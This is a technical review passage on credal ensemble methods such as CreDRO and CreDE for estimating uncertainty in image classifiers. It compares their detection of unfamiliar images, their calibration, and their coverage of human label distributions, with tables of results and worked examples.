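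The retest covers only three runs at one ensemble size. Löhr and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but it beat both CreDRO and the credal wrapper, so they had little to gain from a tie between those two. They also used the entropy difference or interval width throughout, so they didn't repeat the comparison between EN-DRO and a deep ensemble.

CreDRO's lead on tissue slides from unfamiliar scanners also remains. For that experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the deep ensemble with a published recipe and adapted the same recipe for CreDRO, so a mismatch in set-up is less likely. But they included neither the credal wrapper nor EN-DRO, so the lead could come from the loss, the score or both.

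### Random reweighting and wrong labels

The best evidence that the robust loss itself contributes comes from training with some wrong labels. Wang and colleagues corrupted 10% or 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random and trained ensembles of five networks. Their control, CreRAM, is a variant of CreDRO that gives extra weight to a random fraction of each batch instead of the images with the highest losses. If any uneven weighting were enough, CreRAM should do as well as CreDRO. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, with clean CIFAR-10 test images as the familiar data.

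| Wrong labels | Unfamiliar images | CreRAM | Credal wrapper | CreDE | CreDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | SVHN | 88.7 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 92.2 |
| 10% | CIFAR-100 | 84.9 | 86.2 | 85.9 | 87.1 |
| 20% | SVHN | 83.8 | 83.7 | 81.0 | 88.9 |
| 20% | CIFAR-100 | 78.9 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 83.6 |
| 20% | Fashion-MNIST | 81.6 | 84.4 | 93.3 | 89.8 |
| 20% | ImageNet | 78.4 | 80.8 | 81.7 | 82.9 |

CreDRO beat CreRAM by 2.2 to 8.2 points. Random reweighting was slightly better than ordinary training on SVHN and worse on the other datasets, so uneven weights alone don't explain CreDRO's lead. CreDE was best on Fashion-MNIST at 20% noise, 3.5 points ahead of CreDRO. It scored the same at 10% noise, while the credal wrapper's score fell by almost 5 points from 10% to 20%.

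This comparison also seems fairer than the one on clean labels, judging by the individual members' accuracies. The columns give CreDRO's δ values, which CreRAM presumably uses too.

| Accuracy (%) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.625 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.875 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreDRO, 10% wrong labels | 90.4 | 90.4 | 90.5 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| CreRAM, 10% wrong labels | 88.8 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 89.9 | 90.4 |
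| CreDRO, 20% wrong labels | 85.4 | 85.0 | 85.1 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| CreRAM, 20% wrong labels | 81.3 | 81.6 | 82.7 | 83.5 | 84.1 |

At δ = 1, both methods use ordinary training, and their networks were about equally accurate. The credal wrapper's networks had similar accuracy, at 89.6% to 89.8% with 10% noise and 84.1% to 84.6% with 20%. With 20% noise, CreDRO's ordinarily trained member was slightly less accurate than these. The unexplained advantage from the clean experiment is much smaller here or absent.

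With 20% wrong labels, the accuracy of CreDRO's members also rises as δ falls, from 83.8% to 85.4%. The members belong to the same ensembles, so a difference between experiments can't explain the trend. The rise is surprising because wrongly labelled images could make up as much as 40% of the examples that the δ = 0.5 member trains on. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the losses on wrong labels are too erratic to dominate the selection, but this is untested because they don't report how many wrongly labelled images each member selected.

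Doubling the gradient could still explain part of the gain. CreRAM doesn't control for that, because the average over a random half of a batch has the same expected gradient as the average over the whole batch. The random control is also missing from the experiment on clean labels, where CreDRO's advantage is most in doubt.

### Rare cases and missing ones

Löhr and colleagues also tested the robust loss on a single network in a simulated triage problem. Patients were healthy or had flu or sepsis, and the program could send them home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending a septic patient home carried the highest penalty. Some septic patients had unusual symptoms, and in the main experiment the training data included only about 6 of 120 such patients.

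One of the baselines, SQwash, trains on the average of the highest losses in each batch, which is essentially the same rule that CreDRO uses. Löhr and colleagues varied the number of unusual septic patients in the training data from 0 to 120. SQwash avoided the catastrophic decisions when the training data included any of these patients, but failed in the same way as an ordinary network when it included none. Their credal method, which predicts wider intervals for patients unlike those in the training data, had nearly the same worst-case cost regardless of how many were included.

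In this small artificial problem, the robust loss helped with a group that was rare in training but did nothing for one that was absent. Images from entirely new classes, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles, are like the absent group.

### How much the members disagree

On familiar images, CreDRO's probability intervals are no wider than an ordinary ensemble's, though they should be if training members for different shifts makes the members disagree more. The table gives the interval width on CIFAR-10 test images, averaged over the ten classes, and the average accuracy of the individual members in the 20-member ensembles.

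| Method | Average interval width | Average member accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CreRL | 0.027 | 93.5 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.021 | 94.3 |
| CreDRO | 0.018 | 95.4 |
| CreDE | 0.0009 | 94.2 |

Dividing the width by the members' error rate gives 0.39 for CreDRO and 0.37 for the credal wrapper. So relative to their error rate, the two sets of members disagree by about the same amount, and robust training has no clear effect on disagreement.

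CreDE's intervals are about twenty times narrower than CreDRO's, because CreDE averages its members' intervals instead of taking the extremes. Yet with five members, CreDE's AUROC was within about a point of the credal wrapper's on every dataset, so very narrow intervals can still rank images well.

For detecting unfamiliar images, it matters more whether robust training widens the intervals on those images. Wang and colleagues plotted CreDRO's interval widths on several datasets for different values of $\delta_G$, but their main text associates wider intervals with a smaller $\delta_G$, while the caption associates them with a larger one. Either way, the AUROC hardly changed with $\delta_G$, so any effect on the widths had little influence on detection.

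### Other ways to make members differ

A robust loss is only one way to add variety to an ensemble. CreRL starts its networks from deliberately different initial predictions and can stop their training early. It measures a network's fit by its relative likelihood, which is the probability the network gives to all the training labels divided by the probability the best-fitting network gives them. Each network's relative likelihood only has to reach a threshold α, so a lower α allows more varied networks that fit less well.

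Lowering α can reduce accuracy substantially. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, the fifteenth member was 93.3% accurate at α = 1, 91.1% at α = 0.95 and 84.9% at α = 0.2. Wang and colleagues chose α = 1, the setting with the most complete training, because it gave CreRL its best detection results. CreRL's intervals were still about a quarter wider than the credal wrapper's, but with five members the two methods' detection scores were within 0.5 points of each other on every unfamiliar dataset. In the retest, with ten members and α = 0.95, CreRL scored slightly lower than the credal wrapper on all six CIFAR-10 tests.

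Credal Bayesian deep learning is closer to CreDRO because each ensemble member is trained under a different assumption. The members are Bayesian neural networks, each with a different prior (the distribution assumed for its parameters before training). Löhr and colleagues used ten networks, with prior standard deviations from 0.1 to 3. The ensemble's AUROC was 89.2% on SVHN and 86.7% on CIFAR-100, well below the credal wrapper's 97.1% and 91.8%.

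The likely reason is that these networks are worse classifiers. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, they averaged only 87.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. CreDRO avoids this problem, since its members are at least as accurate as ordinary networks. But in the retest with shared settings, CreDRO detected unfamiliar images about as well as networks that differed only in their random seeds.

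## Whether the tests measure calibration

Even a clear lead in AUROC would not have shown that CreDRO's uncertainty was better calibrated, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. An ensemble can have a high AUROC even when its probability intervals are far too narrow.

### The same ranking at ten times the width

Suppose two ensembles estimate the probability that a scan shows a tumour for each of four scans, two from a familiar scanner and two from a new one. Both ensembles give the same central estimates, but the second ensemble's intervals are ten times as wide. The "error" is the distance between the central estimate and the true probability, so an interval contains the true probability if the error is at most half the interval's width.

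| Scan | Error | Width, ensemble 1 | Contains the truth? | Width, ensemble 2 | Contains the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scanner | 0.04 | 0.01 | No | 0.1 | Yes |
| Familiar scanner | 0.10 | 0.04 | No | 0.4 | Yes |
| New scanner | 0.12 | 0.03 | No | 0.3 | Yes |
| New scanner | 0.30 | 0.08 | No | 0.8 | Yes |

Both ensembles have an AUROC of 75%, because the scan from the new scanner has the wider interval in three of the four pairs. The AUROC is the same even though the first ensemble's intervals always miss the true value and the second's always contain it. Accuracy after rejection has the same limitation, because rejecting the most uncertain quarter removes the same scan for both ensembles.

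CreDE comes close to this example in practice, since its very narrow intervals ranked images almost as well as the credal wrapper's much wider ones.

### Four different questions

Claims of "better uncertainty" can refer to at least four properties, and each needs its own test.

| Question | Usual measure | Tests of robust ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| Do unfamiliar inputs get higher scores than familiar ones? | AUROC | CreDE and CreDRO on unfamiliar datasets |
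| Under shift, do wrong predictions get higher scores than correct ones? | Accuracy after rejection | CreDE and CreDRO on Camelyon17 |
| Under shift, does confidence match accuracy? | ECE on shifted data | DRE on corrupted images and Waterbirds |
| Does the credal set contain the true distribution? | Coverage | CreDE on three datasets with many human labels |

A method can do well on one test and poorly on another. CreDE ranked unfamiliar datasets well, but on Camelyon17 its accuracy fell when the most uncertain tiles were rejected.

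The most direct evidence of better calibration under shift is that DRE lowered ECE on corrupted images. CreDRO's ECE was measured only on clean CIFAR-10 test images. Neither the DRE paper nor the CreDRO paper presents detection results as evidence of coverage. Wang and colleagues make the weaker claim that better detection indicates more informative uncertainty.

### Why a credal set has no ECE

ECE compares accuracy with one confidence per prediction, but a credal set gives a range. Suppose an ensemble gives its chosen class an interval of 0.6 to 0.9 on each of 100 images, and 75 of its predictions are correct. The ECE is 0.15 using either the lower or the upper bound, and zero using the midpoint. Intervals of 0.74 to 0.76 would also have an ECE of zero at the midpoint, so using the midpoint ignores the width. Using either bound counts width as an error.

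CreDRO's reported ECE is calculated from the averaged prediction. Wang and colleagues point out that it is therefore the same whether the credal set is the box or the convex hull, and they say that extending ECE to credal sets needs further research.

One possible extension would require only that accuracy fall inside the average interval. An interval from 0 to 1 would always pass, so the test would also need to consider width. Averages can also hide errors. If the interval is 0.6 to 0.9 for every image, and the true probability is 1.0 for half the images and 0.5 for the other half, accuracy is about 75%, which falls inside the interval even though the true probability for each image falls outside it.

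### Checking against many human labels

Coverage tests each image separately. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* defines it as the proportion of inputs whose true distribution p* lies in the predicted credal set $\mathcal Q$:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[p^*(\cdot\mid x_i)\in\mathcal{Q}(x_i)\big]$$

A set containing every possible distribution has 100% coverage but is useless, so the paper also measures efficiency, which is 1 minus the average interval width. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which smaller sets are more informative but usually cover less.

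The true distribution of labels for an input is normally unknown, but the proportions of human labels can approximate it if enough people label that input. CIFAR-10H provides about 51 labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. ChaosNLI has 100 labels for each pair of sentences, which annotators judged as entailment, contradiction or neither. QualityMRI contains 310 magnetic resonance images with quality ratings from several radiologists.

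| Dataset | Coverage, CreDE (%) | Coverage, credal wrapper (%) | Average width, CreDE | Average width, credal wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 0.1 | 45.3 | 0.022 | 0.393 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.4 | 45.0 | 0.001 | 0.037 |
| QualityMRI | 18.8 | 35.5 | 0.208 | 0.392 |

Neither method beats the other on both size and coverage, because CreDE's sets are smaller and the wrapper's cover more. But on ChaosNLI, CreDE's sets contained the human distribution about once in a thousand cases, so they are not a believable range of probabilities. The wrapper's sets also missed the human distribution more than half the time on every dataset.

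Higher coverage can even occur alongside worse detection, as it does with CreRL at lower values of its threshold α, which allow more varied networks. The table gives results for 20-member ensembles trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Coverage (%) | Average width | AUROC, SVHN (%) | AUROC, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreDE | 9.4 | 0.001 | 94.3 | 91.2 |
| Credal wrapper | 45.0 | 0.037 | 95.7 | 91.6 |
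| CreRL, α = 1 | 49.8 | 0.050 | 94.8 | 91.6 |
| CreRL, α = 0.8 | 58.1 | 0.106 | 90.6 | 88.4 |
| CreRL, α = 0.4 | 68.0 | 0.176 | 73.9 | 79.6 |
| CreRL, α = 0.2 | 75.4 | 0.234 | 58.2 | 70.0 |

As α fell from 1 to 0.2, coverage rose by about 26 points while the AUROC on SVHN fell by about 37. The intervals also widened on familiar images, so those images became harder to separate from SVHN images. Anyone choosing α by AUROC would pick the value with the lowest coverage in the table.

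The human labels only estimate the true class probabilities. If the true probability of "cat" is 0.8, the proportion of "cat" among 51 labels has a standard error of 0.056, which is larger than the average width of the credal wrapper's intervals on CIFAR-10. An interval that contains the true probability could therefore miss the measured proportion by chance.

Unanimous labels also make coverage hard to interpret. Credal ensembling, which uses the convex hull of ordinary networks' predictions, had zero coverage on CIFAR-10 but an AUROC of 95.5% on SVHN. When every annotator chooses the same label, the other nine classes have a measured probability of exactly zero. Softmax outputs are always positive, so neither the hull nor the box strictly contains such a distribution. The wrapper's 45% coverage therefore probably depends on rounding. The problem should matter less on ChaosNLI, where people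 disagree much more often.

Coverage also can't be measured for entirely new classes. For example, a photograph of a house number has no correct distribution over animals and vehicles, however many people label it.

### The truth at the edge of a CreDRO set

CreDRO's training affects where the true distribution is likely to fall in the credal set, because the top-δ loss isn't generally lowest at the true probabilities. Löhr and colleagues prove more generally that when a loss ignores everything below a threshold, the true distribution isn't the best prediction for an input whose possible labels have losses on both sides of the threshold. In their example, the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the threshold is a cross-entropy of 0.5, and the best prediction is about 0.61 and 0.39.

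The identical blurred photographs from earlier, 70% of them labelled "cat" and 30% "dog", show what this means for an ensemble. With perfect training, five CreDRO members would give these probabilities:

| δ | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cat" | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The interval runs from 0.50 to 0.70, with the true value at its upper end. If the member with δ = 1 gave 0.69 instead, the interval would miss the true value. The set allows for overconfident networks but not overcautious ones. This may be useful if ordinary training produces overconfidence, since the set would then extend towards the true value.

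It is unclear whether this improves coverage in real CreDRO ensembles. Löhr and colleagues plot coverage against efficiency for credal methods on CIFAR-10 but give no numerical values. CreDRO's intervals are about as wide as the credal wrapper's, so its coverage may be similar.

### Testing a set with ordinary labels

Most datasets have only one label per input. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) introduced a statistical test that works with such data. The test counts a credal set as calibrated if at least one weighted average of its members' predictions is calibrated, and uses resampling to check whether the remaining calibration error could be due to chance. The paper applied this test to deep ensembles and dropout networks.

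*A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) identifies a limitation of the earlier test, which keeps each ensemble member's weight the same for every input. Suppose an ensemble's predictions are correct for 60% of day photographs and 60% of night photographs. Member A gives a confidence of 0.6 by day and 0.9 at night, and member B does the opposite. For each photograph, one member has the right confidence, but if there are equally many day and night photographs, every fixed mixture has an average confidence of 0.75, so none is calibrated. A test that lets the weights depend on the input can use A by day and B at night.

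The 2025 paper also warns that the earlier test's random sampling may make a mixture seem better calibrated than it is. Its own test finds the weights by optimisation.

Passing these tests is easier than achieving coverage. A network that gives every image the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, is calibrated even if it is wrong about the probability for each image. A set that includes this prediction could therefore pass without containing the true distributions. Very large sets can also pass, so width still matters. Even so, the tests would be useful for CreDRO because they could be run on shifted data such as Camelyon17 without collecting more labels.

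### Is detecting unfamiliar data a fair test?

Löhr and colleagues cite a more basic objection to using OOD detection at all. A position paper by Li and colleagues (2025) argues that the task is misspecified for supervised classifiers. An ensemble's uncertainty is about which label an input should have, while OOD detection is about whether the input came from a different dataset.

Which dataset an input comes from doesn't determine how uncertain its label is. A handwritten "I" shown to a digit classifier comes from an unfamiliar dataset, but "1" is clearly the closest match among the ten digits. A badly smudged digit from the familiar dataset may have an uncertain label. An AUROC test penalizes low uncertainty for the letter and high uncertainty for the smudged digit, even though both could be reasonable estimates of uncertainty about the label.

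Löhr and colleagues don't claim to resolve this problem, but their method addresses the second question more directly. It measures the evidence near an input, giving more weight to training images with similar internal features. If all the nearby evidence, $e$, supports one class, the lower probability for that class is $\alpha^{1/e}$ and the upper probability is 1. With α = 0.95, the interval is 0.995 to 1 when $e$ is 10, but 0.006 to 1 when $e$ is 0.01. An image unlike any training image therefore gets a wide interval even if the network predicts a label with high confidence. This helps explain the method's good detection results, but a wide interval may still give little information about which label is correct.

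Wang and colleagues defend OOD detection as a practical proxy for epistemic uncertainty, which has no ground truth. The lack of ground truth is a good reason to use a proxy, but it doesn't show that OOD detection is an accurate one. Even a perfect proxy would depend on the chosen model, because the model affects which uncertainty counts as epistemic.

Wang and colleagues mention a partial alternative when discussing evidential deep learning, where a single network predicts its own uncertainty. Juergens and colleagues (2024) compared those predictions with a reference distribution that describes how a model's output would vary across fresh samples of training data, and found that the confidence bounds differed substantially. However, this reference covers only uncertainty from a limited sample, and networks trained on different samples could still share a mistake, as in the example of cows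 on grass.

Researchers can also test the decisions that follow from an uncertainty estimate. In the triage simulation by Löhr and colleagues, the penalty was 20 for sending a septic patient home and 8 for admitting a healthy patient to intensive care. Their complete method reduced the average penalty of the worst outcomes from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the mean penalty from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the same decision rule to the credal wrapper's sets also reduced the worst penalties, but it sent nearly every patient to intensive care and roughly tripled the mean penalty.

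Unlike AUROC, this test can detect intervals of the wrong size, because widening every interval can change the chosen action. The result also depends on the costs, so a method that works well for triage might not suit another task.

### Which shifts reweighting can represent

The argument that hard examples may come from minority groups applies when a shift makes those groups more common. It doesn't follow that hard training examples resemble images from a new scanner or a new class.

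The cap of 1/δ on each example's weight makes the limit precise. If P is the training distribution, the top-δ loss considers only distributions Q for which

$$Q(x,y)\le\frac{1}{\delta}\,P(x,y)$$

If P gives an image no probability, Q can't give it any either.

| Change in future data | Can reweighting represent it? |
|---|---|
| A group grows from 10% to 20% | Yes, if δ is at most 0.5 |
| A group grows from 10% to 50% | Only if δ is at most 0.2 |
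| Labels on identical images change from 70/30 to 50/50 | Yes, if δ is at most 0.6 |
| Every scan becomes darker than any training scan | No |
| Images come from a new class | No |

Even a shift inside the ambiguity set may have no effect on training. For example, the set includes distributions with more easy images, but these never give the worst loss, so the network isn't trained for them.

Difficulty and novelty are different, as the example of a new scanner shows. Suppose the training scans have brightness values between 0.4 and 0.5, and scans from the new scanner have a value of 0.7. Reweighting the training scans cannot raise their average brightness above 0.5. The hardest training scans may show tissue that is difficult to classify at any brightness, whereas the new scanner changes the brightness of every scan, including the easy ones.

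The training loss, cross-entropy, doesn't apply to images from a new class because computing it requires a correct label. A house number, for example, has no correct label among CIFAR-10's classes, which are all animals and vehicles.

Most tests of CreDE and CreDRO use new classes, artificial image damage or new scanners, which are shifts outside the methods' ambiguity sets. Success on these tests would show that robust training generalises beyond the shifts it represents, but it could fail them and still be useful when group sizes change. Waterbirds is a closer match to the ambiguity sets, because combinations of bird and background that are rare in training are much more common in the test set.

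Camelyon17 could provide a similar test for CreDRO. Researchers could include a small share of Philips tiles in the training data and double that share in the test data. With δ = 0.5, the ambiguity set would contain this shift, and the tumour labels would let researchers measure both ECE and accuracy after rejection.
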